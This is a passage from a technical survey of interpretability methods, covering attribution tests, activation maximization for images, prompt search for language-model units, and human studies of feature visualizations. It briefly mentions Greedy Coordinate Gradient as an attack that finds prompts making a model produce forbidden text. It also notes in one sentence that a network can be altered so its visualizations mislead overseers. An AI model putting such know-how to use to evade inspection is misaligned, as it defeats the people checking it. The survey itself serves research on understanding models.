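where ε is the smallest effect that matters and δ is how far the input may move. For an effect of 1 per cent, a movement of 5 per cent and L = 1, the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.4, and five trials give a chance of 92 per cent. For ten pixels that can change independently, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 trials for a chance above 90 per cent, and the number grows exponentially with more pixels.

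The number of combinations of pixel values grows exponentially, so it makes sense to ask a narrower question, such as whether a scan's diagnosis depends on a hospital stamp. Testing this takes only a few runs per scan, with the stamp replaced by plausible background or by another hospital's stamp. A saliency map is still useful because it can highlight the stamp in the first place. Studies with human users are needed to find out whether maps actually help people find such faults.

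### Same scores, different logic

Simple logical functions show how much a single score per input leaves out. The function "x₁ AND x₂" outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, while "x₁ OR x₂" outputs 1 if either is. When both inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0, the Shapley value gives each input 0.5 for both functions. Yet setting one input to 0 changes the output of AND but not of OR.

Schwenke and Atzmueller use data sets built from such rules because the possible correct reasons are known. They added inputs that had no influence on the answer and checked whether these scored lower than the relevant ones. In their earlier experiments, many methods gave irrelevant inputs scores above zero, and no method captured all the needed information in every scenario. An input with a low but visible score may therefore have had no influence on the answer. The score of an input that is certain to be irrelevant,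 such as a strip of random pixels that was also present during training, is a more realistic reference point than zero.

Scores for pairs of inputs can separate the two functions. One such score is

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

It is 1 for AND, where both inputs are required, and −1 for OR, where either input is enough. The drawback is the number of pairs, which is 499,500 for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. It proves that one score per input is inadequate even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, which complements the result of Bilodeau and colleagues for flexible models.

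Another approach is to train the model on inputs with parts masked out. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model from the company Guide Labs. Because the model is trained on masked inputs, an occlusion test doesn't give it an unfamiliar kind of input. Its final step also adds up contributions from labelled concepts, which makes that part of the explanation exact. According to the company, the model comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Training with masks removes one common objection to deletion tests, but it doesn't help with models already trained without them.

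### What to report with a map

Since the result depends on so many choices, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that rely on attributions. It asks researchers to state the assumptions behind their scores, which the survey groups under five headings:

| Choice | Question it settles | Example of a statement |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for an input to be absent? | "We replaced hidden regions with blurred ones" |
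| Reference | What is the comparison? | "The baseline was a black image" |
| Path | How does the method get from the reference to the input? | "A straight line with 100 steps" |
| Perturbation distribution | Which changed inputs did the method sample? | "4,000 random masks on an 8 by 8 grid" |
| Conservation rule | How do scores pass from layer to layer? | "LRP with a stabiliser of 0.1" |

No method involves all five. For example, a plain gradient map has no path or reference, but its user should still name the target logit and say whether the map distinguishes positive from negative values.

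A study should also report the details of its tests. If it randomises weights, it should give the similarity measure and say which layers it randomised. If it uses deletion, it should give the size of the removed pieces, what replaced them, the class whose probability it followed and the result of removing pieces in random order. Without the random-order result, a reader can't tell whether an area of 0.30 under the probability curve is good.

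## Generating an input that maximises a unit's activation

Activation maximization starts from a unit and searches for an input that activates it as strongly as possible, whereas a saliency map starts from a given input. The search changes only the input and keeps the network's weights fixed.

### The objective and the loop

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the method its name. They looked for the input x with the highest activation a(x) among all inputs of a fixed length ρ:

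maximise a(x), where ‖x‖ = ρ

The length ‖x‖ of an image is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to photograph classifiers and replaced the fixed length with a penalty:

maximise S(x) − λ‖x‖²

Here S is the logit of a class and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The search is a loop called gradient ascent:

1. Start from random noise or a blank image.
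2. Run the network and read the unit's activation.
3. Compute the gradient of the activation, minus the penalty, with respect to every pixel.
4. Add a small multiple of this gradient to the image.
5. Repeat until the activation stops rising.

Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step to the average norm of the training images. Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros and added the average training image at the end, because their network expected inputs with that average subtracted. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses the same update (step 4). Later work has mostly changed the penalty and how the program stores the image.

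If a neuron outputs max(0, sum) and the starting noise makes the sum negative, the activation and its gradient are both zero, so the image never changes. Maximising the sum itself, as Erhan and colleagues did, avoids this.

### Units with one best input or two

A unit that computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ has the gradient (3, 4) everywhere. With no limit on the input, each gradient step of size 0.1 adds (0.3, 0.4) to the input and 2.5 to the activation, so the activation grows without limit. If the input's length can be at most 1, the best input is (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction as the weights and gives an activation of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. A search that starts at (1, 0) and rescales the input to length 1 after each step raises the activation from 3 to 4.04, then to 4.56, and so on towards 5.

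The penalty gives the same direction but not always the same length. With λ = 2.5 the result is again (0.6, 0.8), while λ = 0.5 gives (3, 4) and an activation of 25. Activations are therefore comparable only between images made under the same limit.

A unit that computes max(x₁, x₂), again for inputs of length at most 1, has gradient (1, 0) when x₁ is larger and (0, 1) when x₂ is larger. A search from (0.5, 0.4) increases x₁ and ends at (1, 0), while a search from (0.4, 0.5) ends at (0, 1). Both results have an activation of 1, and neither search reveals the other maximum. For such cases, Erhan and colleagues suggest averaging the results, keeping the one with the highest activation, or showing them all. Averaging is a poor choice here because (0.5, 0.5) has an activation of only 0.5.

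Erhan and colleagues started from nine random inputs for each unit, using small networks trained on handwritten digits or on 12 by 12 pixel patches of photographs. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, even in the third layer. They also tested each pattern on the other units and found that it mostly activated the unit it was generated for. Units in large photograph classifiers are often more complex, so trying several starts is worth the extra time.

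### Why the first images look like noise

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, report that running the plain loop on a large photograph classifier produces an image full of noise and fine patterns to which the network responds strongly. Engineers call such patterns high-frequency because their brightness changes from one pixel to the next.

The number of pixels partly explains this. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the gradient at each value has an average size of 0.01, then changing every value by 0.01 in the direction that increases the activation raises it by about 15, although no viewer would notice the change. Adversarial examples, images with imperceptible changes that make a classifier mislabel them, depend on the same sensitivity, and Olah and colleagues consider the two phenomena closely related.

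The design of the network also favours certain patterns. Suppose a filter three pixels wide moves along a row two pixels at a time. Pixels then fall alternately into one window and two, so if the weights are equal, the gradients along the row are 1, 2, 1, 2. Repeated gradient steps add this pattern to the image. Olah and colleagues think that strided convolutions like this one, together with pooling, are an important cause of the noise, but say that they do not fully understand it.

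The problem is worse in newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used a vision transformer to generate images for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The images had far more high-frequency content than real photographs. The researchers did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG.

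The unit really does respond to the noise, so the search hasn't made a mistake. But such noise rarely occurs in photographs, so it is little help in understanding what the unit does in ordinary use. Every remedy adds an assumption that moves the search towards more natural images, and some features of the resulting image come from that assumption.

### Penalties on size and roughness

A penalty on length keeps pixel values small but does not distinguish noise from shapes. For example, the rows (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1) have the same length. Total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, is 3 for the first row and 1 for the second, so penalising it favours the single edge over the stripes. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect.

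These penalties favour smooth images. A uniform grey row has a total variation of 0 and any edge raises it, so the search is penalised even for genuine edges, and the image for a unit that detects fine fabric may be a vague patch. A bilateral filter, which blurs within areas but not across strong edges, reduces this loss of detail. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) obtained more recognisable images by combining several such measures.

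### Random shifts and rotations

A second remedy shifts the image slightly at random before every step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after a shift can build up. Suppose a unit's weights along a row are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. One-pixel stripes that match the weights activate it strongly, but a shift of one pixel reverses the sign of the sum, so the average over the two positions is zero. By contrast, a shape 20 pixels wide still overlaps its original position by 95 per cent after the same shift.

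Olah and colleagues used these settings for most of their published images:

- They padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding.
- They ran 2,560 steps with Adam, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.05.

The movements can make a unit look less selective than it is. If a unit responds only to lines at one exact angle, its image will suggest that it responds to a range of angles.

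### Searching in frequency space

Any image is a sum of waves of brightness, from slow ones that cross the whole picture to fast ones that change at every pixel. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). Olah and colleagues stored the image as a list of waves and used the gradient to adjust the waves instead of the pixels. They scaled the waves so that every frequency had equal energy for typical photographs, and they treated colours similarly.

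The scaling changes how fast each wave in the image grows. Suppose the program multiplies the stored number for a low-frequency wave by 10 and the one for a high-frequency wave by 1. The multiplier acts twice, once on the gradient and once when the program turns the stored numbers back into an image. If adding the same amount of either wave would raise the activation equally, plain gradient ascent makes the low-frequency wave grow 100 times as fast.

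Unlike a penalty, this doesn't change which images have the highest activation. Fast waves still appear if the gradient keeps pointing towards them. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether the method only speeds up the search or also leads it to different results. In practice a search stops after a limited number of steps, so the image still shows the head start given to slow waves, which comes from the statistics of photographs rather than from the unit.

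### Image generators as priors

A prior is a model of which inputs are likely. In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues used as their prior the generator from a generative adversarial network, which learns to turn a short list of random numbers into a realistic image. The search adjusts the list, the generator produces an image from it, and the gradient passes back through both the network being studied and the generator. In 2017 they learned a prior with its own gradient, so that each step could make the image more likely and also increase the unit's activation. They could also generate varied images for the same class.

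Olah and colleagues report that learned priors give the most photorealistic results, but that it may be unclear which parts of the image came from the unit and which from the prior. Suppose a unit responds to anything round and red. A generator trained on food photographs and used as the prior might draw a tomato with a green stalk, and a viewer would conclude that the unit detects tomatoes. Optimising the image again without the generator can expose such additions, because the stalk should disappear if the unit doesn't respond to it.

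### Fixing the frequency magnitudes

Fel and colleagues tried to produce natural-looking images without a generator. Their method, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves. It fixes each wave's magnitude at its average over real photographs and searches only over the phases, which halves the number of values to adjust and removes the need for a penalty. They reason that people recognise objects mainly by phase, so the method can still produce any recognisable shape. MACO keeps only two random changes to the image during the search, added noise and crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average.

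On three networks, MACO's images resembled photographs of the target class more closely than images made with Olah and colleagues' method. Six other networks, which were not used in the search, classified 48 to 97 per cent of MACO's images as the target class, depending on the pair of networks, compared with 20 to 64 per cent for the older method.

Making the images more realistic lowers the activation. In one comparison, removing the crops, the noise and a mask that hides unimportant areas raised the logit from 5.1 to 11.7 and made the images less like photographs. The fixed magnitudes also prevent MACO from drawing some subjects accurately. A fine, regular mesh concentrates its strength in a few frequencies, so MACO can't reproduce one accurately even for a unit that detects nothing else. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing a spurious feature may require an image with an unnatural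 spectrum, which is a limitation for anyone who uses the method to look for faults.

### Choosing what to maximise

The same loop works for any quantity with a gradient:

| Target | Quantity to maximise | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron at one position | One cell of a channel | A pattern in one place; the rest stays as it started |
| Channel | The sum of all its cells | The pattern repeated across the image |
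| Whole layer | The sum of all squared activations | A mixture of whatever the layer responds to, known as DeepDream |
| Class | The logit | Parts or views of the object, often several at once |
| Direction | A weighted sum of activations | A combination, such as a mosaic in black and white |

For classes, the logit is usually a better target than the probability, as it is for saliency maps. In the earlier example, lowering the dog logit from 1.0 to −1.0 raises the cat probability from 0.66 to 0.83 without making the image any more like a cat. Simonyan and colleagues got poor images when they maximised probabilities, and so did Olah and colleagues, who add that the softmax may simply be harder to optimise through.

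Directions have become a more common target as researchers have moved away from single neurons. *SALVE* (2025) visualises the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations using a few active components out of many. Each component corresponds to a direction. *SALVE* combines penalties on length and total variation with random transformations, the same methods used for single neurons. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to maximise the summed activation of the neurons that contributed to a particular prediction.

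### One image or several

A single generated image can mislead even when it is accurate. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron whose first generated image looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. A more varied set included images without eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded mainly to fur texture. Real photographs supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

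Olah and colleagues produced varied sets of images by generating several together and subtracting a term for their similarity. Suppose a unit computes max(x₁, x₂), and a pair of inputs is scored by the sum of their activations minus their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two copies of (1, 0) score 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, so the score favours finding both inputs. Olah and colleagues measured similarity inside the network, by comparing which channels were active together, so that moving the same texture elsewhere would not count as variety.

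If the diversity term is too strong, it produces images that differ in ways that don't reflect the unit. The unit 3x₁ + 4x₂ has only one best input of length 1. When similarity counts five times as much, the best pair of inputs is 120 degrees apart, and each has an activation of 2.5 instead of 5. Printing the activation beside each image shows this drop. Olah and colleagues also saw unrelated details, such as eyes, appear only because the images had to differ.

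Another way to get varied images is to start from different real photographs. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune tried this in 2016, with limited success according to Olah and colleagues. Some units yield a mix of subjects whatever the method. One neuron, for example, yielded images of cats, foxes and cars. Such polysemantic units need separate checks.

### Real inputs that activate a unit most

The main alternative to generating an input is to search a large data set for one. A researcher runs the network over the data set, records every unit's activation for every input, and displays the inputs that activate each unit most. These top-activating examples are always natural and need no penalty or prior.

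Erhan and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that it's unclear how many of the examples that most activate a unit to keep, what they have in common, and which part of each one matters. Cropping each photograph to the area that feeds the unit helps with the last problem. Looking at middling activations as well as the highest ones helps with the first two, because the strongest examples may all come from one narrow group. For language models, *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a procedure that stores each feature's 1,000 highest activations, samples 15 of them evenly, and brackets the tokens that activated the feature.

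Real examples can't separate things that always occur together. If every photograph of a sheep in the data set also shows grass, the top examples will not reveal whether the unit detects sheep or grass. A generated image can show wool without grass. Olah and colleagues regard this as the main reason for generating images, and they use real examples to test what the images suggest.

Scanning 1.3 million photographs takes 1.3 million forward passes, but covers every unit in the network at once. Generating one image in 2,560 steps takes about as long as 7,700 forward passes, if a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one. Generating one image per unit is therefore faster than scanning only for up to about 170 units.

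### Recent methods for images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) generates an image whose activations have a similar distribution to those of real reference images, instead of maximising the activation directly. The reference images are either random photographs of a class or the patches that activate a hidden unit most. Suppose a channel has the values (0, 0, 1, 5) for a real image and (4, 5, 4, 5) for a generated one that repeats the same ear everywhere. Sorting both and averaging the squared differences gives (16 + 16 + 16 + 0)/4 = 12. The search lowers this number, which removes the repetition. For hidden units, VITAL first multiplies the activations by their relevance to the target unit, calculated with layer-wise relevance propagation, so that background such as grass counts less.

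VITAL and MACO were compared on class images generated from five classifiers. CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text, identified the right class for 56 to 68 per cent of VITAL's images and 4 to 18 per cent of MACO's, compared with 65 to 71 per cent of real photographs. VITAL took about 40 seconds to generate a class image, against 23 to 28 for MACO, and two to three minutes to generate an image for a hidden unit.

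These figures measure how recognisable the images are, and VITAL has an advantage because it copies statistics from photographs of the class. If a network identified zebras by stripes alone, VITAL could still draw legs and a head, because other units respond to those in the reference photographs. The low figures for MACO contrast with Fel and colleagues' own results. The two teams used different networks and image sizes, so neither set of scores gives a general ranking.

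Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask for a whole distribution of images instead of one extreme. Among all distributions with a required average activation, they choose the one closest to natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution gives each image the weight

(how common the image is) × e^(β × activation)

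where a larger β favours stronger activation. Suppose 90 per cent of photographs do not activate a feature, 9 per cent activate it at 1 and 1 per cent at 2. Keeping every photograph above zero gives a set in which nine out of ten have the weaker activation. With e^β = 10, the shares become 32 per cent at 0, 32 per cent at 1 and 36 per cent at 2. Strong examples are now well represented, but a third of the images do not activate the feature at all, so a user would probably choose a higher β.

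To sample from this distribution, they use a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many small steps, and push each step towards higher activation. They report that this works for features of the image model DINOv3. Methods that control a diffusion model through a text prompt lose anything the words leave out, and this method avoids that problem. But "how common the image is" now means the diffusion model's estimate of how common it is. Görgün and colleagues warn that such models can introduce artefacts, a problem that earlier generators also had.

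### Why text is harder

Gradient ascent changes an input by small amounts, which is impossible for a prompt because it consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁵⁶ prompts of 12 tokens, far too many to try them all.

The obvious approach, optimising the tokens' embeddings and then replacing each with the nearest real token, can lose the high activation that the search found. For example, suppose a unit computes min(x₁, x₂) and the only tokens have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). The search might find (1, 1), where the activation is 1, but both tokens give an activation of 0.

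A softer version lets each position hold a weighted mixture of all tokens and gradually forces the mixture towards a single token. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) reports that Poerner, Roth and Schütze had moderate success with this on small models in 2018, but that a similar attempt on the larger BERT failed.

### Searching for prompts

Thompson and colleagues use only real tokens, and use the gradient only to suggest replacements. They adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack algorithm that searches for prompts that make a model produce forbidden text. The algorithm predicts the effect of a swap from the gradient with respect to the token's embedding. If the gradient is (2, −1) and the current token's embedding is (1, 0), switching to (2, 0) should raise the activation by 2, while switching to (0, 1) should lower it by 3. Because a swap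 is a large change, the prediction can be wrong, so the algorithm runs the model on promising candidates and keeps the one with the highest activation.

Prompts found this way are usually gibberish, the textual equivalent of high-frequency noise. Thompson and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty:

activation − λ × average cross-entropy

The cross-entropy measures how surprising a language model finds each token. Take one prompt with an activation of 5 and a cross-entropy of 4, and another with 8 and 9. At λ = 0.1 the second wins by 7.1 to 4.6, and at λ = 1 the first wins by 1 to −1. Since the best λ varies from unit to unit, their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), uses eight values at once:

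1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient to find the 512 most promising tokens at every position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, each with one token replaced.
4. Run all 256 candidates and keep the best one for each value of λ.
5. Repeat 300 times. Every 30 rounds, discard all prompts but one, to escape dead ends.

EPO gives the user a range of prompts, from readable to extreme. It found the prompt "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" when asked to make Pythia-12B predict "dog" without using the word itself. Prompts that gave "dog" a higher logit relative to the best alternative were much less readable.

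One neuron in Pythia-12B responded to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". It responded even more strongly to combinations such as "i.e. for example", which help to identify the separate triggers but hardly ever occur in real text. Many unrelated prompts also activated the neuron at levels below 5, so a list of the strongest prompts would omit them.

The search is also unreliable. In 60 runs on this neuron with different random starts, the highest activation each run reached ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. A researcher who ran EPO once could have missed the "example" phrases.

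Later methods are designed to make the search more reliable or the prompts more natural. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) describes two extensions that Graham and colleagues (2025) made to EPO. One uses a large language model to generate variations on the current prompts. The other freezes the tokens with the highest activation and uses a diffusion language model to rewrite the text around them.

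ADAPT focuses on finding good starting prompts. It builds them token by token from the model's own predictions, keeps the best at each stage, and sometimes inserts a token in the middle. Because the method measures activation at the last token, a feature that responds to one word could otherwise lead to a prompt that only repeats that word. ADAPT then improves ten prompts in three separate groups, alternating between swaps suggested by the gradient and swaps suggested by the model's predictions. Keeping the groups separate prevents near-copies of one early success from filling the whole set.

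Cardoso and colleagues report that ADAPT consistently did better than EPO, Greedy Coordinate Gradient and a gradient-free search on sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B. They compared the prompts' activations with those that ordinary text produces, which is more informative than using raw activations because features differ in scale. A run takes about 80 seconds on one GPU, so 1,000 features would need about 22 hours. Scanning a data set remains more practical for a survey of that size, and prompt search is better kept for the few features whose data set examples leave doubt about what they represent.

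## Checking what a generated image says about a unit

A generated image usually activates its unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the search succeeds. But the image explains the unit only if the network also processes the image much the way it processes natural inputs, and if a person who has seen the image can predict how the unit will respond to new inputs.

Both conditions fail for this unit:

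a = x₁ + 10 × max(0, x₂ − 1)

Suppose x₁ measures fur texture and x₂ measures a fine noise pattern, and both lie between 0 and 1 in every photograph. The second term is then zero for every photograph, so the unit responds only to fur. But among all inputs of length 2, the one that activates the unit most is about (0.2, 2.0), with an activation of about 10. An image of that input shows almost only noise, and anyone who relied on it would misjudge how the unit responds to photographs.

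### Processing paths

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked for this kind of mismatch in Inception-V1, an image classifier from 2014 that also goes by the name GoogLeNet. They used the units of the last layer, because each of these stands for one class and there is no doubt about what it should respond to. In every layer they calculated the rank correlation between the activations that two images cause. They did this for two photographs of the same class, for two photographs of different classes, and for a photograph and the generated image of its class. They then rescaled the result:

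(generated − different class) / (same class − different class)

If the three correlations are 0.32 for the generated image, 0.30 for different classes and 0.50 for the same class, the score is (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1. A score of 1 would mean that the generated cat activates the layer as a real cat does, and a score of 0 would mean that its activations are no more similar to a real cat's than those of a photograph from another class, such as pizza.

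The score was close to zero through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a generated image may differ from photographs in colours and edges. But the scores were also low in layers that other researchers had described as responding to parts of objects, and the team concludes that the generated images do not explain how the network processes photographs.

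That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence. Photographs of different classes share lighting, backgrounds and ordinary textures, which a generated image lacks. A generated image could therefore activate the units specific to cats but still score zero because it loses as much similarity in other units. The experiment also covered only one generation method and one network. The result is still a good reason to run the comparison on any new method, and if an image scores low, researchers need other evidence that it is relevant to photographs.

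Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its generated images are misleading but its behaviour on photographs barely changes.

### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a user could infer about a function from its highest and lowest points. The user knows which inputs give the maximum and minimum, and what those two values are, and has to predict the output for a new input. Guessing the midpoint of the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. The researchers proved that for neural networks in general, no rule can guarantee anything better, because for every network there is another with the same two extreme points on which the rule is wrong by at least half the range. No rule can even guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether the output is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The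 result also holds for networks trained in the usual way, by minimising the error on a data set.

Two very simple units show how this can happen. Their inputs lie between 0 and 1:

- u = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂
- v = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Suppose two units, u and v, both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1). Their generated images would be identical, even though u is 0.9 and v is 0.1 at (1, 0). Geirhos and colleagues find guarantees about a unit's output for other inputs only for much more restricted functions, such as linear functions of a single input. A weaker guarantee holds if the output can change only slowly and the user knows how slowly, because inputs near the maximum must then produce high outputs too.

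The example of u and v depends on limiting each input separately. If the limit applies to the input's length instead, the best input for a weighted sum points in the same direction as its weights, as with 3x₁ + 4x₂ earlier, and the image does identify the unit. This doesn't hold for deep networks. But the theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't establish how well people predict the units of real networks.

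### Prediction experiments

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well generated images help people predict what activates a channel. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel of Inception-V1 and nine that activated it least, either all generated or all photographs. They then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly. One came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom, which made the task as easy as possible.

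In the first experiment, ten people were right 82 per cent of the time with generated images and 92 per cent with photographs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. With photographs they were also more confident, and about 3.7 seconds faster on the trials they got right. In a second experiment, with 23 people, there was no significant difference between experts and lay people. Accuracy in that experiment with the full set of reference images was 72 per cent for generated images and 91 per cent for photographs. Choosing channels that looked especially easy to interpret made little difference.

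Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues argue that this is still the right test because users want to know how a unit behaves on natural inputs. A more serious limitation is that the task doesn't test whether generated images help people separate things that always occur together, such as sheep and grass. A person who wrongly believes that a sheep detector responds to grass will still choose the correct photograph.

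The same group therefore designed a task in which the participant has to predict the effect of a change. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies. In one, a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered the place where it lowered the activation most, and in the other the place where it lowered it least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more. The study involved 323 crowd workers, with 50 in each of five conditions:

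| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nine generated images | 67% |
| Photographs, photographs with all but one patch blurred, or a mixture of photographs and generated images | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Every kind of reference image helped a little, and generated images did not help significantly more than the others. Two of the researchers did the task and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers. Simple rules did nearly as well without reference images. Choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible scored 63 per cent, as did choosing the copy whose square covered the more uniform area.

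The square may have been too crude to isolate what drove each unit, and a test with finer changes might favour generated images. So far, no experiment supports the claim that generated images give people a better causal understanding than photographs do.

### Larger and newer models

A larger network has more units to represent separate features, so its units might be easier to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), using nine models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, trained on one million to 400 million images. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people on 767 units, using the same two-photograph choice task as Borowski and colleagues.

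With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80 per cent for all nine models, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest. Photographs helped more than generated images did for every model. The gap remained even for a network trained to resist adversarial examples, although generated images worked much better for that network than for the ordinary version.

The experiment also showed that these scores depend heavily on extreme test images. For two of the models, the researchers replaced the most strongly activating test photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, which still activate the unit more strongly than about 99% of photographs do. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were generated images. People had learned to recognise what a unit responds to most strongly, which is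 a small part of its behaviour.

### Curve detectors

A common defence of generated images is that they suggest hypotheses, which other tests then have to confirm. Geirhos and colleagues make the same recommendation: use the images for exploration, not for confirmation. The most thorough example is the study of ten neurons in an early layer of Inception-V1 by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*. Generated images suggested that each neuron detects curves at a particular angle, and images generated with a diversity term showed curves too. The researchers then tested the hypothesis in several other ways, concentrating on one neuron for the more laborious tests:

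- They sampled photographs from the whole activation range. The strongest activations came from matching curves, weaker ones from flat or tilted curves, and values near zero mostly from straight lines. The most negative values, before the neuron's max(0, ·) step, came from curves turned by more than 45 degrees.
- Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. His categories corresponded well to different activation levels.
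- Many of the top photographs showed clocks, so the neuron might have been a clock detector. Attribution to the previous layer showed that the clocks' curved edges were responsible.
- They rotated photographs. As one neuron's activation faded, that of the next neuron in the family rose.
- They drew artificial curves and varied the radius, angle and colour separately. The angle mattered a great deal, while the colour hardly mattered. Some simple drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average.

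In *Curve Circuits*, a 2021 follow-up, researchers added another test by hand-building artificial curve neurons based on the method they had found in the network's weights. These neurons responded to drawn curves much as the natural ones did.

The evidence is strong because the tests could have failed independently, but the label "curve detector" is still incomplete. The neuron that the researchers studied most closely was active in 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly. To judge which cases matter, they multiplied each activation value by how often it occurs. For example, if ten inputs activate a neuron at 1 and one input activates it at 30, the strong input accounts for 30/40, or 75 per cent, of the total. By this measure, images that Cammarata had labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent. Some of the rest contained faint curves that he had missed. Barely visible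 changes to the drawn curves could also shift the activation by several standard deviations.

Neurons that detect curves are also unusually easy to check. A program can draw curves in any size and direction, which is much harder to do with dogs' heads, and the neurons are only a few layers from the pixels. Even so, Cammarata and colleagues spent months on a study they had expected to take a week.

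### Polysemantic units and superposition

Curve detectors appear to have a single function, but many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated things, like the neuron that yielded images of cats, foxes and cars. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), polysemantic neurons become more common in the later layers of Inception-V1, and neurons in the first layers of language models are often extremely polysemantic.

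A likely cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that with many more features than neurons, the average neuron must respond to more than one. The layer can still tell the features apart if each has its own direction. Bereska and Gavves compare such a network to a compressed version of a larger one in which every neuron would represent one concept. Superposition may not explain every polysemantic neuron. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition and polysemanticity as related but distinct, and suggests that superposition may cause some of the polysemanticity that occurs in practice.

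Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three things:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 |
| Sheep | 0.7 | 0.7 |

An image generated for neuron 1 may show only a cat and omit sheep, which activate the neuron at 0.7. Or it may show a cat and a sheep together, with an activation of 1.7, and so suggest a combination that hardly ever occurs in photographs.

Visualising the sheep direction instead of a single neuron only partly helps. The activation along that direction is 0.7 × neuron 1 + 0.7 × neuron 2. A sheep gives 0.98 and a cat or a car alone gives 0.7, but a cat beside a car gives 1.4. This interference does little harm as long as cats and cars rarely appear together, but a search for the image with the highest activation will find the combination. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a similar problem in a language model, where several polysemantic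 neurons jointly represent the phrase "social security". Other inputs can activate these neurons even more strongly than the phrase does.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Researchers train sparse autoencoders to find such directions automatically, so the unit they visualise is now often a feature instead of a neuron. For the layer above, a successful autoencoder would have one feature each for cat, car and sheep. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the method to the network Cammarata and colleagues had studied and found additional curve detectors, which filled gaps between the angles that the known neurons covered. It used both photographs and generated images to interpret the features.

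The image that maximizes a feature can still mislead. Autoencoders usually remove weak responses, so suppose the sheep feature subtracts a threshold of 0.8 and outputs zero if the result is negative. A cat or a car alone then gives 0, but the two together give 0.6, more than the 0.18 for a sheep. Real photographs are less likely to mislead in this way, as long as few of them show a cat beside a car.

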